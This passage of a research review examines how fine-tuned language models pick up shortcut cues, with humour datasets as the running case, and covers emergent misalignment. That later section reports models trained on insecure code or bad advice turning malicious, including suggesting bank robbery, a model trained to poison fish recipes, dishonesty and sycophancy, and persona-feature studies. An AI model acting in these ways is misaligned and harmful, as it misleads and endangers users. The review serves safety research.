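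Most real models would fall somewhere in between. If a is a model's accuracy on texts where cue and label agree, and b its accuracy where they disagree, then

in-distribution score = 0.98a + 0.02b

balanced score = 0.5a + 0.5b

A model that is always right when the cue agrees with the correct label, and right half the time when they disagree, would score 99 per cent on the ordinary test and 75 per cent on the balanced test. It would beat the pure "today" detector by one point on the ordinary test and by 25 on the balanced test. In an ordinary test set of 1,000 texts, only about 20 would help to tell the two models apart.

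Training has the same weakness, because only 100 of the 5,000 texts contradict the "today" rule. A large model could memorise those 100 and still apply the rule to the rest.

### Measuring how easy a cue is to use

Whether 100 exceptions are enough depends on the cue, the concept and the model. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict which rule a fine-tuned model will adopt. One is how easily the cue and the concept can be extracted from the model's pre-trained representations, the lists of numbers it computes for a text. The other is how many training examples contain one without the other.

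These experiments were designed to explain an apparent contradiction in earlier research. Simple classifiers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Yet a fine-tuned BERT model judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because it relied on the words the sentences share instead of using that information. In its training data, the first sentence did imply the second in 90 per cent of the pairs with this kind of overlap.

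In their set-up, a target feature t always determines the label, and a spurious feature s often occurs with it. A text can have both features, neither, only the cue or only the target. They measured the evidence against the cue as

evidence = number of cue-only examples / number of training examples

In the invented example, the 50 serious texts containing "today" give a figure of 1 per cent. The 50 jokes without the word are further evidence, but Lovering and colleagues left such target-only examples out of their training sets.

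They measured how easily a model can read a feature by its minimum description length, or MDL. Imagine that two people have the same list of texts, and one has to tell the other which texts contain the feature. The sender transmits the answers in blocks. After each block, both people train the same classifier on the answers so far and use its predictions to encode the next block more briefly. The total length in bits is

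MDL = Σ −log₂ p(y_i | x_i, earlier blocks)

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer y_i for text x_i. If the classifier soon detects the feature reliably, the later answers need hardly any bits and the total is small. A low MDL therefore means that the feature is easy to read, and the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) compares the cue with the concept. Above 1, the concept is the easier of the two.

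### Experiments with numbers and grammar

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network, without pre-training, on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, which had a minimum description length (MDL) of about 400 bits. They paired it with four target features, including the presence of the number 1 (about 300 bits) and a match between the first and last numbers (about 398,000 bits).

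When the target was the number 1, the network made no errors once 200 of its training sequences (0.1 per cent) contained the cue alone. But it kept relying on the wrong rule when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, even with a large share of such sequences.

The researchers then fine-tuned pre-trained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of cue and target. In one pair, the target was the correct use of words such as "ever", which need a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The cue was the presence of a negative word, which both sentences contain.

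For each pair, they started with 2,000 training sentences and raised the share of cue-only examples in steps from 0 to 50 per cent. They recorded the lowest share at which a model's F1 exceeded 0.99. The easier the target was to read relative to the cue, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

When the concept was easier to read than the cue, the models used it even if no training example separated the two. When it was much harder to read, they needed many counterexamples, although they were able to learn it. Without a competing cue, BERT and T5 exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every target concept.

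Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes the model's choice of feature. The 20 pairs came from only three grammatical constructions, so they are not 20 independent tests. A stronger experiment would first train a model further to make one feature easier to extract, then check whether fine-tuning needs fewer counterexamples.

### What a model brings from pre-training

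If extractability does matter, pre-training partly determines what a model will learn from a set of jokes. Experiments on smaller models that don't process language support this. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label, a network tends to strengthen the one that is easiest to extract from the untrained network, sometimes even when a harder feature predicts the label better.

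*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained new classifiers on top of networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard feature. The labels depended on both features, but the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one as the features became more predictive. So even if a model has learned a concept, a classifier trained on top of it may still favour a simpler feature.

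Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove such a preference. *LEVI* (2024) illustrates the problem with a linear model. Suppose that pre-training has given the model a weight w₁ on a misleading feature x₁, and that x₁ is zero in every fine-tuning example. With a squared error, the gradient for that weight is

∂(y − ŷ)²/∂w₁ = −2(y − ŷ)x₁ = 0

where y is the right answer and ŷ the model's prediction. Training never changes w₁, so the old cue comes back into play when x₁ reappears. If the fine-tuning data have a misleading cue of their own, the model ends up with both. A real language model shares its weights among many features, so training on other texts could change its response to x₁ too, but nothing guarantees that the change would be an improvement.

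More pre-training may also help. Lovering and colleagues mention concurrent work by Warstadt and colleagues on how much pre-training text RoBERTa needs before it shifts from relying on surface features to relying on grammatical ones.

### An inference about jokes

None of these experiments used jokes, so applying their results to humour is an inference. A stock formula is a few fixed words, which a language model can detect easily. A pun is probably harder to detect, because the model has to work out how both meanings fit the context. A model fine-tuned on puns should therefore rely on the formula unless its training data includes many examples with the formula but no pun.

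Only about 0.15 per cent of the test texts in the standard pun collection have one of Zangari and Marcuzzo's six stock patterns without being puns. If the training texts are similar, they give a model hardly any evidence against relying on the patterns.

Most puns in the collection contain none of the six patterns, so a model has to recognise them by some other means, though that may be another shortcut. In Lovering and colleagues' planted experiments, by contrast, the training data never included the target without the cue, so the models were under less pressure to learn anything else.

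The same reasoning explains why altered jokes, such as the tweets that Horvitz and colleagues used, make useful training data: they still look like jokes, so they contain the cue without the humour. Training on varied joke datasets, as Turgeman and colleagues tried, can also weaken a cue, but only if the datasets don't share it.

Researchers could test this inference by calculating the MDL of "contains a pun", from matched pairs, and of "contains a stock formula" for both RoBERTa and a newer model. They could then fine-tune each model with different numbers of altered puns. If "contains a pun" were easier to extract from the newer model, but that model still needed as many counterexamples as RoBERTa, the theory would not carry over well to humour.

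A cue can also enter through another model's labels, as may have happened when Chen and Eger trained BART on titles that a classifier had labelled. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed a strong model that learns from a weaker one's labels. In their simplified mathematical setting, the strong model always outperforms its teacher with enough data if exceptions to the cue are equally common in both models' training sets. The advantage shrinks, and may disappear, as the difference between the two proportions of exceptions grows. Their experiments were mostly on images, so the results are only a rough guide to what would happen with jokes.

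### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied cues that are sequences of parts of speech rather than particular words, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follow this pattern. In the paper's introductory example, a model answers "France" to both.

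They planted such a link by taking facts from Wikipedia and giving each kind, such as facts about countries or artistic genres, its own sentence pattern. They worded every sentence neutrally, to say only that two things were related, so that phrases such as "is located in" could not reveal the subject. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples.

The models then had to complete facts in a familiar pattern or in one that training had linked to another kind of fact. The researchers also varied the wording with antonyms and random words, which kept the grammatical pattern but changed or destroyed the meaning, and with paraphrases, which kept the meaning but changed the pattern. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the instruction-tuned versions gave the expected completion.

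| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

Switching the pattern lowered accuracy by 51 points for the smallest model, 41 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest. With the usual pattern, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models' answers depended little on how the sentence described the two things.

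Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models linked grammar to subject, but the results for random words complicate this. The random-word sentences kept the right sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy fell to between 13 and 24 per cent. The models must have relied on something more specific than grammar, perhaps familiar phrases. The neutral wording also makes some errors hard to judge. A sentence in which a person merely has an established relationship with something could be completed truthfully with either a birthplace or an occupation. Apart from the name, the sentence pattern was almost the only sign of which fact the researchers wanted.

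They also looked for the effect in finished models, using tasks from a public collection of instructions. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69 per cent on patterns counted as familiar and 36 per cent on those counted as unfamiliar. The figures were 100 and 44 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and 85 and 48 per cent for OLMo-2-7B. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent on both.

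This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the experiment with the planted cue. The researchers did not know which patterns each model had seen with which inputs, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with one wording will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms. The method would therefore produce a gap even if the model had learned no link between pattern and subject. The researchers could confirm training on the tasks for only one of these models, OLMo-2, and they did not test reasoning models.

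The result with the planted cue still matters for humour, because a joke formula can be a grammatical pattern filled with different words each time. "Don't Transliterate, Use Context!" and "Don't Do the ASR, Use Acoustic Patterns!" share few words but have much the same structure. Counting words in an audit would reveal "Don't" but might miss the rest of the pattern.

A larger model did not solve the problem in this experiment. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their study of invented biographies, where they could adjust the strength of the cue. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined another fact, such as a birthplace. Otherwise they chose the fact at random from k possible values, so the surname was a correct guide in a share of cases equal to

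agreement = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With two possible values, a ρ of 0.96 would give the 98 per cent of the invented example.

They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data. As ρ rose, the models more often guessed instead, and larger models were no better. Guessing from a surname is reasonable when surnames are usually informative, but the models stated their guesses as facts. When ρ was 0.9, most methods for detecting false answers missed these guesses.

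### Whether supervised fine-tuning is to blame

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If supervised fine-tuning itself encourages shortcuts, better joke data would only partly prevent them.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed between training and test. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to switch to "left" and "right" in the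 test.

All the models started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then gave it either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of single navigation steps that were correct, under the changed rules.

| Task | At the start | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
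|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse in navigation is striking because the model could follow the new directions quite well before the extra supervised training. The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker in the card game, where it added only three or four points and left at least 85 per cent of games unsolved. It also depended on supervised fine-tuning. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage, every run failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under new rules when they started with a model that had received too much supervised fine-tuning.

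Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the preference for easy cues either. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with GPT-2. The model had to continue film reviews positively if a target feature was present and negatively otherwise. In one version, the target was a rating above six out of ten and the cue was the word "review" in front of the rating.

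Again, the model needed more counterexamples when the target was harder to read. One fairly easy target needed only 1 per cent cue-only examples, the rating needed 5 per cent, and a target based on counting spaces needed 50 per cent. The experiments used small models and one cue at a time, and the researchers excluded runs in which training had clearly failed. But the result counts against a simple rule that models learn shortcuts from supervised learning and concepts from reinforcement learning.

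### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that Chu and colleagues' supervised models had failed because the training prompts never varied. If every prompt includes the instruction that a king counts as 10, the model can ignore it and still get every answer right. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, the training data contain no evidence against the old rule.

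They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98 per cent of puzzles. When the prompt replaced the commands with numbers or letters, it solved none. The researchers then gave it a prompt with the new commands but still scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93 per cent. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use the new commands.

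The researchers fixed this by varying the instructions, using random words as commands and explaining them in each training prompt. The model then solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with commands it had not seen, and none in the secretly mismatched test. The card game results were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of games that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | J, Q, K = 10 | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
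|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| Worked reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied rules alone helped a great deal when the face cards counted as 5, but hardly at all under the rule that Chu and colleagues tested. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the models had not practised. The models succeeded because they were trained on worked reasoning, in which the example answers include the steps to the solution. The paper's claim that varied prompts resolve the earlier failure is therefore too strong for the card game.

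Lin and colleagues also took the worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently pass on an approach that generalises, but reinforcement learning had helped to produce this one. For each model, they reported scores from the stage of training with the best average on these same tests, which may make all the scores slightly too high.

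Fixed prompts also can't explain everything in the original comparison, because Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning used a single rule too and did better. Other researchers have suggested that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does. Lin and colleagues added a penalty during supervised training for moving too far from the starting model, which helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

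### Longer training and stronger models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the amount of training and the starting model also matter. They fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had improved little in other subjects, and it was worse at following instructions. These results matched the earlier reports.

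When the researchers continued training for eight passes, performance on several other tasks first fell and then rose above its starting level. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent. Researchers who stopped early could have mistaken a temporary dip for a permanent limit. Much more aggressive training, however, eventually made the model worse, even at mathematics.

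Repeating the problems helped even when the number of training steps was held constant. Eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9 per cent on the science questions, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass over all 20,480. This is mildly encouraging for humour datasets, which are often small. But repeating short labels such as "funny" could just help a model memorise them, and a label contains far less to learn from than a long solution.

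The content of the examples also mattered less than one might expect. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game, and its science score still rose to 53.0 per cent. Training on varied mathematics problems with the reasoning removed gave only 48.3 per cent. Apparently the model had learned useful habits from the Countdown solutions, such as checking an answer and going back after a mistake. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions, but gained little or got worse.

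These experiments did not plant a cue, so they show that supervised fine-tuning can generalise but not that it avoids shortcuts. Lin and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to creative writing. A program could check the answers in these experiments, such as whether a sum equals 24, but jokes have no equivalent check, and a score based on human or model preferences may reward the same formulas as the training labels. In humour, the closest equivalent to worked reasoning is an explanation that names the two meanings of a pun. Researchers could fine-tune one model on labels and another on labels with explanations, then compare them on altered puns.

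### Why natural cues are harder

Planted cues are easier to isolate than natural ones. A planted word such as "today" is either present or absent, and it has nothing to do with whether a text is funny. A natural cue such as a joke formula may be part of what makes the text funny, and it often comes with a particular length, tone and subject. Removing one of these cues may leave the model with several others.

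Natural cues also differ in how they relate to the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts irrelevant cues, such as added exclamation marks, with cues that are relevant but not sufficient, such as the words that two sentences share. In tests on synthetic data, irrelevant cues became harder to read from a model's representations as their link with the label weakened, while relevant cues stayed easy to read even when they no longer predicted the label.

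A joke formula seems closer to the relevant kind of cue, since people also use it to recognise jokes. A model that had learned to handle puns properly might still represent the formula clearly. Finding the formula inside the model would then not prove that the model uses a shortcut, and methods that remove unwanted directions from a model's internal representations could remove something useful.

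Another difference is that the target feature always gives the right label in the planted experiments, whereas humour labels depend on people who may respond to the cue themselves. Suppose that in the invented example the word "today" influences the annotators, and they mislabel 60 of the 100 exceptions. The cue now agrees with 4,960 of the 5,000 labels, or 99.2 per cent, while a perfect joke detector agrees with only 4,940, or 98.8 per cent. A model would therefore score higher by using the cue than by detecting jokes perfectly, both in training and on a new test set labelled by the same annotators.

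## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Some researchers have fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of text, such as short pieces of computer code, and found that the models' answers to questions about politics or money changed too. A model that had learned only the surface patterns of its training examples should behave much as before on inputs without those patterns, so this is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can teach more than that. However, the evidence does not come from jokes, and the models often learned something nobody wanted.

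### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no training example gave its name. All these cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match figures from pre-training.

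Ten models were each fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. They assigned the right local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The training examples never mentioned food, so the models must have linked the number to what they had learned about the city before fine-tuning.

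In another task, the models learned from the results of coin flips. A single flip gives almost no evidence of whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time, and telling the two apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could still use the probabilities the model gave to tell which coin it had trained on. Those models had evidently combined information from many examples.

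However, the ability was unreliable. When the hidden rule had no name, the models predicted the training data almost perfectly but were poor at identifying the rule, though better than the baseline. The models trained on distances were also less accurate for cities within 2,000 kilometres, probably because they had not been trained to give short distances. A model can therefore link a number to Paris and still answer less accurately outside the range it was trained on.

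### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Treutlein and colleagues designed their data to contain a hidden fact. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws, and the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used 44 test questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure answers to the same requests. Extra training on programming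 was therefore not enough to cause the effect.

The researchers got similar results when they trained models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on whether incoherent answers are counted. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code and asked it eight unrelated questions 100 times each. They classed 59.1 per cent of the answers as misaligned, but only 4.0 per cent after removing incoherent ones. Nearly all the answers in the higher count must have been incoherent, so the lower figure is the better measure of the effect.

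In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but presented it as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that no emergent misalignment appeared, so the flaws in the code can't have caused the effect alone. The model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about whoever wrote the code. Hiding a flaw in someone else's software suggests malice in a way that supplying a flawed program for a lesson doesn't.

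Gilligan-Lee and colleagues express this idea as a sum over personas, the kinds of character in whose voice a model can write:

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

Here x is the question, y the answer and p a persona. In their account, training on insecure code makes a malicious persona more likely for every question, including those unrelated to code. Suppose the persona's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.08 and it gives a harmful answer half the time. Its harmful answers would then rise from 0.05 to 4 per cent of all answers.

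The teaching control is imperfect because the two datasets also differ on the surface: requests for teaching material contain different words. But it is hard to see why those words would affect an answer about ruling the world unless the model had used their meaning. The result also doesn't show that the model acquired a teacher's persona, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest. The model may have changed less because the request already gave a reason for the flawed code.

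### Old bird names and German cities

A model can generalise broadly and still learn the wrong thing. In an experiment from *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025), a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment.

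*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a similar case with Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained the model only to match numbers with city names, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. The model then began to bring up German nationalism and Germany's imperial and Nazi past, although the training data contained no nationalist text.

These models learned a real pattern, since outdated bird names come from old books. A person who saw only a list of the names might also guess their period, but would not then answer every question as though that period were the present. If the trainers had only wanted the models to use certain names for birds, the models would have learned far too much. They would also be wrong about the current year, so they have not learned a generalisable concept.

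Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a form of shortcut learning. In their account, the way people produced the training data introduced the malicious persona, which is also how dataset artefacts arise. A model that answers every question like a malicious programmer has therefore learned an artefact, though a more abstract one than the full stops a classifier might rely on. A model trained on funny titles might similarly learn to be flippant about everything. That would affect its writing on many subjects, but it would not necessarily have learned to make jokes.

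People find such effects hard to predict from the training data. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers samples of 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would produce. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A recent language model was right in 86 per cent. The datasets came from a project that searched for surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. But Ye and colleagues also cite an unplanned case, in which Anthropic found that training data on business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

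### How far the effect reaches

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this broad effect as uneven across test questions. A prompt's resemblance to the training data can make a large difference. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors*, for example, the researchers trained another model to add a toxic ingredient to about 30 per cent of its fish recipes and to keep its other recipes safe. The model then gave dangerous advice unrelated to recipes when the prompt mentioned something related to the sea.

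That model had generalised from poisoned recipes to harmful advice, but the subject of the prompt still worked as a cue. Similarly, a model trained on funny scientific titles might learn to make several new kinds of joke but make them only when the input looks like an abstract.

The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. The correlation between size and the effect was 0.67 after training on code and 0.90 after training on medical data. Smaller models can still show the effect, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found when a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 2.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent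 of the time and remained almost entirely coherent. These studies used different data and measures, so their rates are not directly comparable.

If larger models are more susceptible, it may be because they learned more distinct personas in pre-training. Fine-tuning could then strengthen an existing persona more easily than teach a narrow rule about code. This explanation would fit the experiments with planted cues, in which models tended to adopt whichever feature was easier to detect, but none of these studies tested it directly.

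Some personas also carry over to new fields more readily than others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to act as a particular character in one field and tested them in others, including health and careers. Sycophantic characters and ones that made up facts appeared strongly in the new fields, while evil ones appeared more weakly.

### Features linked to a persona

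The evidence so far comes from the models' answers. Wang and colleagues also looked for the persona inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) into a sum of separate features:

h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, b is a constant, d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is. Most features are inactive for any given text, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. The researchers trained the autoencoder, which had about 2.1 million features, on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data, using activations from the model's middle layer.

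They then measured how active each feature was on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and selected 1,000 whose activity had increased. To see whether these features affected the answers, they added a multiple of each direction to the model's activations:

h′ = h + λd_i

If a feature helps to cause misalignment, a positive λ should make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and a negative λ should make a misaligned model behave better. The researchers concentrated on the ten features that influenced misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. It also became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even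 though the models' answers to the test questions showed no misalignment at that level.

Steering with this feature changed the answers in both directions, which is evidence that the feature affects the behaviour and isn't only correlated with it. The result also suggests that GPT-4o had already learned the persona in pre-training and that fine-tuning made it more active. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, since activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

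Experiments with reinforcement learning add some support. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers think training probably drew on something already in the model. In some of its written reasoning, o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona".

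The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had become less active during fine-tuning. Reactivating some of them made the misaligned models behave better, but suppressing them in the original model often had only a limited effect. Losing these features may therefore contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it.

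The narrow habit of writing insecure code also seems to be partly separate from the broad misaligned persona. Wang and colleagues gave the model trained on insecure code 35 more training steps, each on four good examples. Secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But after longer retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

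### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

If researchers know which direction represents an unwanted concept, they can try to stop a model from using it during training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, the method needs labelled directions, so someone first has to identify what the unwanted concept is. During fine-tuning, it then removes the part of the activations that lies along each of those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the calculation is

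h′ = h − (h · v)v

The model now has to learn the task without that direction, so training is less likely to make the model rely on it. One version of the method finds the directions with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to identify the main directions in which data vary, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder.

The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. The task score is the share of programming answers with a security flaw, so a model that has learned to write insecure code scores high. The methods in the last four rows limit changes to the model's weights instead of blocking its activations.

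| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote flawed code for 39.9 per cent of the requests, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this by 54 percentage points. The PCA version of CAFT kept 83 per cent of that gain, and the autoencoder version kept 88 per cent. The model could therefore learn most of the narrow task without the blocked directions, so the task and the persona do not depend on exactly the same directions. The lower task scores suggest that the blocked directions also carried some information the task needed.

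The two rows for a labelled direction suggest that training can change which directions represent a concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found this direction by comparing the model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers, then stopped training from changing the weights along it. Misalignment was low after one pass through the data but came back after two. They think the model had come to represent the persona in other directions.

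### Finding the direction without labels

GRASP, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proposed in May 2026, does not require anyone to identify the unwanted concept in advance. It starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small update, ΔW, for each of many weight matrices. GRASP then breaks down each update into simple parts and takes the largest:

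ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Roughly, v₁ is the input pattern that this part responds to, u₁ is the change that it makes to the output, and σ₁ is its size. Finally, GRASP discards the updates, starts training again, and removes the same part from every new gradient g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the gradient lies in that direction. Training can no longer increase the model's reliance on this direction, but the model can still use what it learned there in pre-training. CAFT, by contrast, blocks the whole direction during training.

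The method assumes that the unwanted feature is the same in every training example, so its small pushes on the weights add up. The real task has many parts, such as different types of security flaw, so its pushes go in many directions. If the unwanted push has average strength α, the task's average push has strength m, and the task is spread evenly over r directions, then with a very large dataset

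match between true and estimated direction ≥ 1 − 2m / (α√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose that the unwanted push is five times as strong as the task's. With 16 task directions the match is at least 0.9, but with only one it might be as low as 0.6. For a weak cue or a simple task, the formula guarantees nothing.

On insecure code, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to zero in 800, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. After three passes, it kept 97 per cent of the task-score gain from ordinary fine-tuning. On bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a difference of fewer than 20 answers. The model followed the style of the medical training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning.

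The training data in a third experiment is closer to an ordinary humour dataset, because people wrote it. The researchers trained the same small model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70 per cent of which GPT-4o had classed as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. They then asked it about other political topics, such as immigration and gun control. The average probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

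Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report that GRASP improved the substance of the financial advice, but it did so only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 1.69 out of 5, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 0.77, and GRASP reached 0.99. Most of the drop remained, so the political slant can't have been the only thing in the posts that made the advice worse.

The GRASP results suggest that one main direction in the weight updates can account for much of a broad change in behaviour. But the researchers chose datasets that seemed to meet their assumptions, and they recommend inspecting a direction before removing it, because the calculation doesn't show whether the model has learned something people would want to keep.

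### Sarcasm, but no jokes

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on jokes to see whether its behaviour changed elsewhere. Peyrard and colleagues studied how a model recognises satire and found an attention head that marked the funny word in satirical headlines, but they did not test how training on satire affects the model's other answers.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, because six of their ten features involved sarcasm or something similar, such as understatement and scathing reviews. Some of their training data gave cartoonishly bad advice, such as never to see a doctor. Models trained on it gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them.

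GPT-4o therefore seems to have had features for sarcastic writing already, and fine-tuning could activate them without any examples labelled as humour. Training a model on funny titles may be able to draw on similar features, instead of teaching it only a few openings. But the comparison used one training run per dataset, and the grader put satirical and absurd answers in the same category. The results don't show whether anyone would find the answers funny.

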